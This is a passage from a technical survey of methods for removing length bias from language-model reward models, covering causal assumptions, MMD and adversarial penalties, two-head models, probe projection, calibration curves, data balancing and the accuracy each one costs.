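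They also try the conditional version because developers mostly care whether a model can produce answers like the chosen ones. Their graph doesn't support this version, since the label is a common effect of length and the rest of the answer, as in the numerical example. If the conditional penalty works better on real data, their graph can't explain why, but a different one might.

#### Thoroughness causes length

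When a writer includes a safety step, the answer becomes more thorough and therefore longer. Padding or tightening the text would change its length but not its thoroughness, so counterfactual invariance to length is still a sensible target. Requiring marginal independence from length would be a mistake, because even a perfect reward model would score longer answers higher on average.

Fawkes and Evans give a general rule for choosing which variables to hold fixed. An invariant score is independent of the attribute once we hold fixed a set of variables that blocks every non-causal route between the two, provided that none of them lies on a causal route or downstream of one. Here, thoroughness alone is enough. Overall quality works only approximately, because among equally good answers, the more thorough ones must be worse in some other respect, such as accuracy. Among those answers, a score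 that reflects thoroughness well but errors poorly would still vary with length, even if length had no direct effect on it.

#### Difficulty or skill causes both

Suppose that skilled writers' answers are long 80% of the time and correct 90% of the time, while unskilled writers' answers are long 20% of the time and correct 50% of the time. For any one writer, correctness does not depend on length. If the two groups write equally many answers, 82% of long answers are correct, compared with 58% of short ones. Padding an answer would not change a score that measures correctness, but the score would still violate marginal independence, because its average is 24 percentage points higher for long answers.

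This case differs from the confounded case in the first row of Veitch and colleagues' results, which calls for the marginal condition. Their common cause influences the label directly, whereas skill influences it by improving the text. Correctness belongs to the part of the text that length does not affect, yet it is statistically related to length, and their proof rules out such a relationship.

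Wang and Veitch describe a similar problem in medicine. Tests measure both the causes and the effects of a disease, and all of them may be confounded with patients' demographics. The probability of disease given its causes remains stable from one hospital to another, but neither form of independence captures that.

Prompt difficulty is easier to hold fixed than the writer's skill. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a penalty computed within prompts holds difficulty fixed, while a penalty pooled across prompts does not. Holding skill fixed requires knowing who or what wrote each answer.

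#### Length contributes to quality

A model that must answer in 50 words has to leave things out that it could include in 200. Length now causes quality, and counterfactual invariance is itself the wrong target, since it requires the same score for both answers. The designer should remove only the effect that length has when information stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid do(L=l,\, I=i)] = \mathbb{E}[r \mid do(L=l',\, I=i)] \quad \text{for all } l, l', i.$$

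Here $I$ is the information in the answer, and $do(\cdot)$ means setting a variable rather than observing it. The difference between the two sides is the controlled direct effect of length. When it is zero, length can raise the score only by adding information.

Whether a correction removes real quality signal depends largely on what it holds fixed. *RRM* (2024), a paper on training robust reward models, describes the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares language models, as using a controlled direct effect. That correction holds length fixed, so a model that uses extra words to say more gets no credit for them. *CoLD* (2025), which deals with process reward models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, comes closer to the equation above. Its graph has separate arrows from correctness and length to the score, and its method subtracts the effect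 of length while holding correctness at a reference value. However, most prompts have no single variable like correctness that covers everything length may legitimately contribute.

In *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) avoid working with individual paths because someone has to judge which paths to allow, and because the resulting effects are harder to estimate from data. That judgement is not straightforward, since whether a path is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Lamparth and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as the direct contribution of length to true reward, and hedging and sycophancy as mediated contributions. The equation above instead includes comprehensiveness in the mediator. Both descriptions are reasonable, but if a designer hasn't measured information, removing the direct path removes comprehensiveness.

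### How little independence guarantees

The coin-toss rule showed that a score can meet the right condition without being invariant. Fawkes and Evans work out how much the two properties can differ in the simplest possible case, which we can translate into a system that accepts half of the long answers and half of the short ones. If length is unrelated to everything else about the answers, the answers that the system would accept only if long must be as common as those it would accept only if short.

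But each of these two types could make up anywhere from 0% to 50% of the total without changing the observed data, and invariance holds at only one point in that range. Quinzan and colleagues find that conditional independence is sufficient for a weaker kind of invariance, one that concerns the distribution of predictions, but only if the causal graph has a suitable form.

Fawkes and Evans also show that when all variables are discrete, a truly invariant score can, in almost all causal models, use only variables that the attribute does not influence directly or indirectly. If the attribute influences every variable, the score must be constant. The exceptions are coincidences, such as when the attribute changes a number only in steps of two and the score depends only on whether that number is odd.

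This concern applies to length because a writer with 50 words instead of 200 may choose different content, order and phrasing, leaving only the prompt unaffected. A score that depends only on the prompt is the same for both answers in every pair. If some features of the answer, such as whether it mentions the breaker, would have been the same at any length, the score can also depend on those, but the designer has to know which ones they are.

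### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates two ideas behind the word "spurious". One is that no single feature of a text should predict the label, and the other is that changing the feature should not change the prediction. Joshi, Pan and He argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) that neither is right for a feature the label really depends on.

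Two probabilities describe how a feature relates to a label. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example would lose its label if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both for the review's sentiment. The word "not" is often necessary for one sentence to contradict another, but it is far from sufficient.

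Padding a bad answer rarely makes it good, but whether a good answer needs its length varies. The light-switch answer can lose its friendly greeting without getting worse, but not the sentence about the breaker. A single rule that removes length's effect on the reward treats both cuts the same.

Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of removing each kind of feature from the internal representation of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their method repeatedly finds and deletes a direction from which a linear classifier can read the feature. Deleting information about exclamation marks, which the researchers had added, had little effect on accuracy, but deleting information about how many words the sentences share greatly reduced accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples.

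The label and word overlap were statistically independent in this experiment's training data, so the model lost more than a shortcut. It used word overlap in combination with other features. In one of the paper's synthetic tasks, similarly, the label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the symbol 2 appears, but not both. The presence of a 2 can be uncorrelated with the label and still be necessary for predicting it. The loss formulas based on correlation therefore apply to constraints on the final score. Removing an attribute from the representation can do more damage, even if the correlation is zero.

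So finding the attribute in a model's representation does not prove the model is biased. When Joshi and colleagues balanced the training data, exclamation marks became much harder to extract, but word overlap stayed about as easy to extract.

### Topic is shared by both answers

Unlike length, topic is usually the same for both answers to a prompt. If poems score a point higher than tax advice on average, that gap doesn't affect comparisons between two poems or between two pieces of tax advice.

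A pooled penalty nevertheless treats that point as dependence on topic. Removing it is harmless, but full independence also requires the scores to have the same spread on both topics. Suppose tax answers score 2 if right and −2 if wrong, while better and worse poems score 0.5 and −0.5. To make the distributions equal, the model might give 1.25 and −1.25 on both topics. Its predicted probability that a rater prefers the right tax answer then falls from 98% to 92%, and for the better poem it rises from 73% to 92%. Best-of-N selection would pick the same answers, but reinforcement learning would give too much weight to small differences between poems and too little to errors about tax.

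Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that the prompt rarely just adds a constant to the reward. A summary should be more concise than a short story, so the model needs information about the task to score length correctly. This makes topic or task a necessary feature in the sense of Joshi and colleagues, and a penalty that removes it from the representation prevents the model from applying the right standard.

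Topic can also be misleading. Medical experts ask more specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon and may like the jargon, so topic becomes a proxy for the rater's tastes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this problem with two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, whose prompts also differed. When each group judged only its own type of prompt in the training data, all the reward models were just under 55% accurate on the unseen combinations of group and prompt type. Accuracy improved when the training data included some of these combinations, and improved further when training also discouraged the representation from encoding the rater's objective, which served as a proxy for prompt type.

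Removing prompt information helped in this case, but the model received each rater's objective as a separate input and had a different output layer for each objective. It could therefore apply the right standard without using the prompt, whereas an ordinary reward model doesn't receive the objective as an input.

### Is "the same answer, but shorter" well defined?

Counterfactual invariance compares an answer with a version of itself that differs only in length. For the answer with the friendly greeting, the obvious way to make that version is to delete the greeting. The answer with the safety step can be shortened in at least two ways, but neither changes length alone. Dropping the step removes a safety instruction. Compressing the whole text gives "Turn off the breaker, test the wires, unscrew the old switch, move its wires to the new one's terminals and screw it in." This has 23 words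 and keeps almost all the content, but it is denser, and a beginner may find it harder to follow.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to rewrite answers and measures how the reward changes. It treats some ambiguity of this kind as unavoidable, because different rewriting instructions change different things and so define different attributes. Rewriting also has side effects, such as corrected typos. *RATE* therefore rewrites the answer a second time to restore the original attribute, then compares the two rewrites, so that both versions contain the side effects.

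This works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward independently of the attribute. The first assumption is plausible for typos when the attribute is sentiment. It is doubtful for length, because shortening an answer may delete a fact, and lengthening it again may add a different fact or none.

Some counterfactual answers may not exist. Lamparth and colleagues' definition of a spurious feature assumes that nearly every answer has a counterpart that differs in that feature and matches on all the others. They point out that this assumption fails for counted features, such as the number of exclamation marks, bullet points or headings, because a very short answer has no room for many of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly note that answers that are both complete and succinct are possible but rare.

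### Why preference data cannot identify the graph

Different causal graphs can produce exactly the same data. Suppose half of all answers are long, 80% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones are thorough, and raters approve 90% of thorough answers and 50% of the others. Length could affect thoroughness here, because a longer answer gives the writer room to be thorough. But the figures fit equally well if thoroughness affects length, with 60% of writers being thorough, and thorough writers giving long answers two thirds of the time and other writers a quarter of the time. Each combination of length, thoroughness and approval has the same frequency in both cases, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

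The two causal structures lead to different results when a developer makes every answer short. If longer answers give writers room to be thorough, the share of thorough answers falls from 60% to 40%, and approval falls from 74% to 66%. If thoroughness instead makes answers longer, writers fit the same content into fewer words, and approval stays at 74%.

This example assumes that someone has measured thoroughness. Ordinary preference data contain only the texts and the choices, and Lamparth and colleagues conclude that such data can at best partially identify the causal structure. Estimating the controlled direct effect of a feature requires either interventions or strong independence assumptions that the data don't justify.

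Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions for predicting raters' choices between answers they haven't seen. No hidden factor can influence both which texts raters see and what they prefer, the relevant features must capture everything that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must have a chance of appearing. Strong correlations between features make the last condition hard to meet in practice. The researchers defined a reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and trained reward models on data with different levels of correlation between the two.

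| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar data is a poor test of whether the model has confused the two features. The correlation was 0.63 in the full dataset these examples came from.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data through targeted interventions instead of relying on the prompts and answers users produce. Randomly assigning length limits would distinguish the two worlds in the example above, but it would measure only how length affects raters' approval. To find out how much of that effect reflects real quality, a developer would still need a measure of quality that isn't affected by the raters' habits.

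## How each debiasing method removes the attribute, and what goes with it

Preference data can't identify the causal graph that produced them, so debiasing methods don't measure how much credit length deserves. Each method removes some statistical association with length and relies on little of value being lost with it. In the two-variable model, where raters judge answers by $S = (g+d)L + \sqrt{1-g^2}\,U$, an ideal method would remove the undeserved credit $dL$ and keep the deserved credit $gL$ and $U$, the merit unrelated to length.

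### Matching score distributions across length bins

To compare the score distributions of their length bins, Wang and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function $k(a,b)$ that gives the similarity of two values. A Gaussian kernel equals 1 for equal scores and approaches 0 as they move apart. If $a$ and $a'$ are random scores from bin $m$, and $b$ and $b'$ are random scores from bin $m'$, then

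$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_m, P_{m'}) = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b).$$

The formula compares the similarity of scores within bins to their similarity across bins. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it detects differences in spread and shape as well as in the average. The training objective adds up the discrepancies between all pairs of bins:

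$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

In the two-variable model, the average judgement rises by $g+d$ for each standard deviation of length, and the penalty is zero only if this whole slope disappears. The order of answers within a bin can stay the same, so the model can still score the light-switch answer with the safety step above the equally long one with the friendly greeting. But the penalty lowers both answers' scores relative to the bin with the short answer, which reduces the lead over the short answer that came from including the safety step.

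Wang and colleagues describe the penalized quantity both as the score and as the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. Penalizing the representation is stricter, because any score computed from a length-independent representation is also independent of length, whereas a length-independent score can be computed from a representation that still encodes length, using length in combination with other features. The word-overlap experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows how damaging the loss of such combinations can be.

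The conditional penalty compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones, so long answers can still score higher overall. Suppose each pair has one long and one short answer, raters choose the long one in 63% of pairs, and the model gives every chosen answer a 1 and every rejected answer a 0. The penalty is zero, yet long answers average 0.63 and short ones 0.37. This gap reflects how often raters chose the longer answer, whether because it was better or out of habit.

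The conditional form removes differences among the chosen answers. If the long chosen answers are better than the short ones, perhaps because they cover more of a difficult question, the penalty removes that advantage.

### Adversaries and kernels

An adversarial penalty replaces the MMD formula with a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict length from the score or from the internal representation. Training alternates between improving the adversary's predictions and changing the reward model to make them worse:

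$$\min_r \max_a \; L_{\text{pref}}(r) - \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(a, r).$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's prediction error. The penalty in Zhao and Gordon's census experiment was of this type.

The adversary's task determines which relationship between score and length the penalty removes. If the adversary assigns probabilities to length bins as well as possible, its error is highest when the score and the bin are fully independent. If it predicts the number of words with squared error, the penalty has no further effect once answers at every score have the same average length. A reward model could meet that condition and still give its highest scores to both very short and very long answers.

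An adversary that reads the internal representation can use any clue to length, including a mention of the circuit breaker, because answers that include this safety step tend to be longer. The reward model can then reduce the penalty by encoding the safety step less clearly. A weak adversary, by contrast, leaves in place any dependence on length that it can't detect.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalize several attributes at once. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, their loss is

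$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, \phi_j)^2,$$

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\phi_j(y_c) - \phi_j(y_r))^2}{\omega_j^2}\right).$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the measured value of attribute $j$, the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. $K$ is 1 when the two answers match on every attribute and close to 0 when they differ greatly.

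$K$ doesn't depend on the score, so it can't make any dependence zero. It requires a slightly larger lead from the chosen answer when the pair matches on the attributes, which gives matched pairs more influence on training. This sensibly emphasizes comparisons in which length can't explain the choice, but the effect is small. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, so a fully matched pair has at most 10.5% more influence than a fully mismatched pair with the same lead.

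Most of the removal must therefore come from the second term, which penalizes linear correlation between the score and each attribute. The attributes include length, vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o's ratings of sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. For helpfulness, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to rate how helpful and informative the answer was. If such a rating has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, a score uncorrelated with the rating can have a correlation of at most 0.8 with quality. The penalty removes more quality signal when the rating is more accurate.

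In practice, the low weight limits this loss of quality signal. $\lambda_2$ also peaks at 0.1, so the penalty for each attribute can't exceed 0.1, whereas the preference loss is 0.69 at a tie. The model can therefore keep some correlation with an attribute that predicts choices well. Ye and colleagues report correlations near zero for length, tone and sycophancy on a separate benchmark, but their analysis doesn't cover helpfulness or creativity.

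Their theory treats operations such as lengthening and shortening as a mathematical group, which requires every operation to have an inverse. Lengthening a shortened answer would have to restore the original exactly. Deleting the safety step has no inverse, because the shorter text no longer contains the information needed to restore the step.

### A second head that training throws away

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two output layers, or heads, that read the same internal representation. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. The preference loss uses their sum, so together the heads must explain the raters' choices. A further term separates them:

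$$\big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell).$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which measures linear association. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with length. The researchers compute the term separately for chosen and rejected answers. After training, they discard the length head and use only $r_Q$ for reinforcement learning.

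In the two-variable model, the heads sum to fit $S$, with $(g+d)L$ in the length head and $\sqrt{1-g^2}\,U$ in the quality head. Discarding the length head therefore removes $gL$, the part of quality that correlates with length, along with the bias $dL$. Nothing in the loss keeps $gL$ in the quality head, because the preference loss depends only on the sum of the heads and the correlation term pushes all dependence on $L$ into the length head.

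Imperfect separation can remove more of the quality signal. If the length head's correlation with length is 0.95, about 10% of its variance comes from something else, and some of that may be merit unrelated to length. To prevent this mixing, *ODIN* adds a third term that makes the two heads' weight vectors orthogonal. But orthogonal weights don't guarantee uncorrelated outputs. The covariance of the outputs is $w_Q^\top \Sigma\, w_L$, where $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the weight vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the internal representation. This can be far from zero even when $w_Q^\top w_L = 0$.

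### Projecting a direction out of the hidden state

Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model instead of training a new one. Just before the last layer, the model represents the prompt and answer as a vector $h$, its hidden state. The method has three steps:

1. Collect hidden states for verbose and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems.
2. Subtract the concise average from the verbose average and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, called a difference-of-means probe.
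3. For each new answer, replace the hidden state with $h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$.

At $\alpha = 1$, the new hidden state has no component along $p$. If the last layer computes the score as $w^\top h$ plus a constant, the edit changes the score by $-\alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$. Here $p^\top h$ is one internal measurement of verbosity, and $w^\top p$ is its weight in the score. The weight is positive if the model favours verbose answers and negative if it penalizes them, so the same edit can correct either bias.

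This edit does not enforce independence. Fein and colleagues measured the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of answers to varied prompts. The edit reduced the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older model that favoured length, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 in a newer model that penalized padding. Some dependence can also remain in other directions. After they removed the best single direction for detecting verbosity, a linear classifier could no longer detect verbosity in one model, but in the smallest Skywork model the classifier still ranked a verbose answer as more verbose than a concise one 77% of the time.

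Removing $p$ also removes quality signal if the hidden state represents quality partly along $p$. Comparing correct solutions to the same problem keeps correctness and topic out of $p$, which is an advantage over a pooled penalty. However, the verbose versions came from a prompt for more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context, so $p$ represents thorough explanation as well as word count. A beginner replacing a light switch, for example, may need that explanation.

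For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built another probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. This comparison doesn't hold correctness fixed, so the probe's direction can include anything that usually distinguishes long answers from short ones.

An experiment on stated confidence shows this loss of quality signal directly. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label the reward model preferred. They then measured how well this preference tracked whether the model could identify the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation at different strengths of removal.

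| Reward model | No removal | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing the full component improved the first model, whose preference for high confidence was mostly unrelated to correctness. In the other two models, full removal deleted useful information about correctness, while removing half the component was harmless or helpful. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the edit reverses the component, and nearly all of that information disappears.

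### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. They estimate the average score $m(\ell)$ at each length and subtract it:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - m(\ell(y)).$$

The simpler version averages the scores of all answers whose length is within a fixed distance of the given length. The other fits a smooth curve by locally weighted regression, which fits a straight line around each length and gives more weight to answers closer to that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers whose scores are far from the curve.

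The method assumes that the original score is the true reward plus a bias that depends only on length. It also assumes that the expected true reward is the same at every length, which means $g = 0$ in the two-variable model. If $g$ is positive, the fitted curve is $(g+d)L$, so subtracting it removes the deserved credit along with the bias.

The correction also depends on the other answers in the dataset, so an answer's corrected score can change from one dataset to another even if its original score does not. On RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark, Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to the same 5,970 answers they then corrected.

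A fixed length penalty is simpler. It subtracts the same amount for every character, and Huang and colleagues used 0.001 points per character as a baseline. A fixed penalty can preserve the quality signal, but only if the designer knows how large the raters' bias is.

### Balancing the training data

Balancing changes the data so that length alone no longer predicts the raters' choices. If the longer answer wins in 631 of 1,000 pairs, a developer can delete 262 of those pairs at random, which leaves 369 wins for each side. This discards about a quarter of the data, including many pairs in which the longer answer was better. The developer can instead keep every pair and give more weight to those that the shorter answer won, which achieves the same balance.

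A reward model trained on balanced choices can still reward length. Suppose raters give the longer answer a 1-point bonus on the Bradley–Terry scale, and that it is otherwise 2 points better or worse with equal probability. They choose it 95% of the time when it is better and 27% of the time when it is worse, or 61% overall. Reweighting the pairs so that the longer answer wins 50% of the time lowers the log-odds of choosing it by 0.45 in both cases. A reward model that fits the reweighted data perfectly still gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.55 points.

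Balancing leaves 0.55 points of credit because it cancels only what length predicts by itself. Since merit also affects choices, length predicts them less strongly across all pairs than among pairs with the same difference in merit. The remaining points contain deserved and undeserved credit in the same proportions as before.

This may help explain why balancing has had limited success. *ODIN* reports that Singhal and colleagues' changes to the training data, including length balancing, either lowered the reward model's accuracy or failed to reduce its correlation with length to a small value.

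### Zero correlation and full independence

The methods differ in how much dependence they remove and in which answers they compare.

| Method | What becomes zero if it fully succeeds | Which answers it compares |
|---|---|---|
| MMD over length bins | All differences between the bins' score distributions | All answers in a batch |
| Conditional MMD | The same differences among chosen and among rejected answers | Answers with the same label |
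| Adversary | Any dependence that the adversary can detect | All answers in a batch |
| Correlation penalty on several attributes | Linear correlation with each attribute | All answers in a batch |
| Two heads | Linear correlation of the quality head with length | Answers with the same label |
| Probe projection | One component of the hidden state | Verbose and concise answers to the same prompt |
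| Fitted curve | Differences in average score between lengths | All answers in the dataset |
| Balanced data | The ability of length alone to predict choices | The two answers in each pair |

Selection can strongly favor long answers even when reward and length have zero correlation. Suppose half of all answers are long and score 2 or −2 with equal probability, while short answers score 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. Long and short answers have the same average score, so the correlation is zero and the fitted curve has nothing to subtract. Yet best-of-8 selection returns a long answer 90% of the time, because that is how often eight random answers include one that scores 2.

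MMD would remove this difference in spread. That helps if the difference comes from a fault in the reward model, but if long answers really vary more in quality, it distorts the scores, as in the example of tax advice and poems.

A linear penalty sometimes removes more than linear correlation. *ODIN* penalizes only Pearson correlation, but Kendall's tau between answer length and the quality head's score, which measures how well the two rankings agree, also fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The quality head therefore no longer tended to rank longer answers higher, although the spread of its scores could still vary with length.

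### Pooled and within-prompt dependence

Removing dependence across a whole dataset can strengthen it among answers to the same prompt. Consider four answers to two prompts:

| Prompt | Length in words | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 3 |
| A | 100 | 4 |
| B | 300 | 0 |
| B | 350 | 1 |

For each prompt, the longer answer scores 1 point higher. But across all four answers, longer answers tend to score lower, because prompt B has long answers and low scores. A straight line fitted to the four scores falls by 0.54 points per 50 words. Subtracting this line removes the overall correlation between length and score, but increases the longer answer's lead from 1 point to 1.54 for both prompts.

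Fein and colleagues observed a milder version of this in five reward models, using 64 answers to each prompt. Huang and colleagues' calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the within-prompt average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Probe projection reduced the within-prompt average to 0.04.

Best-of-N selection chooses between answers to one prompt, so the within-prompt figure matters more for it. A developer could adapt the penalties by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length from the individual values before measuring dependence. This would stop differences between prompts from distorting the correction, but the penalties would still remove the deserved credit for length within each prompt.

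### The attribute and everything correlated with it

Suppose a reward model's score is $I + 0.3L$, where $I$ is the useful information in an answer and $L$ is its length. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Removing only the length term leaves $I$, which still correlates with length at 0.5. Making the score uncorrelated with length requires subtracting $0.8L$ instead, which leaves $I - 0.5L$. This new score correlates with $I$ at only 0.87.

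Lamparth and colleagues formalize the narrower removal. They regress the score on all measured features $\phi_i$ together,

$$r = \sum_i c_i \phi_i + r_\perp,$$

and then subtract $c_i\phi_i$ for the targeted feature. The remainder $r_\perp$ is what the features can't explain linearly, and the coefficients of the other features don't change. In the example, a regression on both information and length finds the coefficient of 0.3. If the designer hasn't measured information, a regression on length alone gives 0.8 and the two kinds of removal coincide. Lamparth and colleagues also stress that the subtraction removes an association, not a causal contribution, and that existing methods act on whole features instead of separating a feature's useful part from its spurious part.

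HEX, an image-recognition method, shows how much legitimate evidence the broader removal can take. Haohan Wang, Zexue He and colleagues introduced it in 2019, in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, to make classifiers rely less on texture. For each batch, one matrix $F_G$ holds the outputs computed from texture alone, and another, $F_A$, holds the outputs computed from texture and other features together. HEX keeps

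$$F_L = \big(I_n - F_G (F_G^\top F_G)^{-1} F_G^\top\big) F_A,$$

where $I_n$ is the identity matrix for $n$ images. This is what remains after regressing the combined outputs on the texture outputs, so it contains nothing that the texture outputs predict linearly.

Suppose a texture output and a shape output each correlate with the correct label at 0.8, and their errors are unrelated. The two outputs then correlate with each other at 0.64 because both are informative about the label. Projecting the texture output out of the shape output reduces the shape output's correlation with the label from 0.8 to 0.37. The projection is meant to remove only texture, but it also removes information about the label that the two outputs share. Projecting out length would likewise weaken any measure of thoroughness if both predict which answers are good.

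### Penalty weight, bin width and batch size

**Penalty weight.** A simplified version of the two-variable model shows why the right $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Suppose training minimizes the squared difference from the raters' judgement plus $\lambda$ times the squared covariance between score and length. The weight on length then falls from $g+d$ to

$$\frac{g+d}{1+\lambda}.$$

This weight equals the deserved weight $g$ when $\lambda = d/g$, the ratio of undeserved to deserved credit. With $g = 0.5$, the best $\lambda$ is 0.6 if $d = 0.3$ and 3 if $d = 1.5$. Choosing $\lambda$ correctly therefore requires knowing this ratio, which can't be determined from preference data.

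For length, Wang and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100. When the reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt, those trained with higher values placed shorter answers nearer the top. On three sets of reviews, they used values of 0.5, 3 and 1 for the unconditional penalty and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 for the conditional one. A value that suits one dataset or type of penalty may therefore not suit another.

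**Bin width.** Wide bins let length affect the score inside each bin. If lengths are normally distributed and each bin holds the same number of answers, 36% of the variance in length is within bins with two bins, but only 4% with ten. More bins also strengthen the penalty if it is summed over all pairs of bins rather than averaged. Ten bins form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, so the same $\lambda$ applies to almost ten times as many terms.

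**Batch size.** Narrow bins need large batches. The simplest way to estimate MMD compares every score in a bin with every score in that bin, including itself. If two bins have the same score distribution and contain $n$ answers each, the estimate still averages

$$\frac{2(1-\mu)}{n},$$

where $\mu$ is the average similarity of two independent scores. For standard normal scores and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, this is 0.21 with four answers per bin. A real difference of one standard deviation between the bins' averages would contribute only 0.18. The model can reduce the false penalty by making all scores more alike, which weakens its distinctions between good and bad answers. An estimator that leaves out the comparisons of scores with themselves avoids this average error but is still noisy.

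Wang and colleagues trained on batches of 128 examples, with 16 on each processor, and tried 10, 20 and 30 bins. If each example is a pair of answers, dividing the whole batch evenly into 30 bins puts eight or nine answers in each, or about four in the conditional version. If each processor computed the penalty on its own examples, each bin would have only about one answer, and the simplest estimate of the penalty would be zero only when all the scores were equal.

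*ODIN* avoids splitting the batch in this way by collecting scores and lengths from all processors before computing the correlation. Even so, random variation alone produces an average absolute correlation of about 0.07 among 128 independent answers, and about 0.2 among 16. Shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change the correlation, so a small batch makes this penalty noisy but doesn't push the scores closer together.

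Fitting the curve requires a similar choice of neighbourhood width. If the neighbourhood is very wide, the average score is nearly the same at every length and the correction removes almost nothing. If it is very narrow, each answer strongly affects its own average. For example, when the neighbourhood contains only five answers, including the one being corrected, subtracting the average removes a fifth of that answer's own score, whatever the reason for that score. Locally weighted regression adapts better to uneven data, but the designer must still choose what fraction of the dataset to use for each local fit.

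## Accuracy lost and gained when length is removed from reward models

Removing length from a score reduces accuracy most where longer answers deserve their higher scores, and experimental results differ on how often they do. Balancing the training data by length lowered one reward model's preference accuracy by nine points, while other corrections left accuracy unchanged or raised it. Several of these results use test labels from raters who may themselves favour longer answers.

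### How much of the preference for length is earned

Hu and colleagues divide the judged quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much information the answer holds given the instruction. To vary only desirability, they told GPT-4 to write answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, offensive or full of unrelated detail, and kept the entropy close to that of its ordinary answers. With GPT-4 as judge, all five kinds lost to ordinary answers much more often than they won.

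The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval instructions within fixed word ranges, and compared these answers with its ordinary ones, which average 364 words.

| Average words | Win rate against ordinary answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 364 |
| 355 | 47.3% | 414 |
| 541 | 62.6% | 435 |
| 708 | 71.2% | 447 |
| 913 | 67.0% | 456 |

GPT-4's preference for longer answers grows until about 700 words and then weakens. The information measure keeps rising, but more slowly. It increases by 51 when answers go from 146 to 355 words, and by only 9 when they go from 708 to 913. A penalty that subtracts the same amount for every word can't fit this pattern, because the value of an extra word depends on how long the answer already is.

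GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers here, so the human part of the study matters more. Twenty-five people who work with language models compared GPT-4's answers with its ordinary reference answers and with reference answers from the same 200-word range as the answer being tested. The last column gives the estimate from length-controlled AlpacaEval, based on GPT-4's verdicts.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People's win rate, ordinary reference | People's win rate, reference of similar length | Length-controlled estimate |
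|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

Matching the lengths roughly halves the advantage of detailed answers, from 11.6 to 6.0 points above an even split. Matching also removes credit for useful extra information, so the drop isn't an estimate of the spurious part of the advantage.

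Hu and colleagues criticize the length-controlled estimate because it scores concise answers 24 points higher than people did. That comparison is a little unfair, since the estimate is meant to compare answers of equal length. When people judged the concise answers against references of similar length, the gap was under 6 points. But for two other models, the correction gave concise answers much more credit than people did even when the competing answer was also short: 25.7% against 7.2% for Llama 3 70B, and 31.0% against 8.6% for Qwen1.5 72B.

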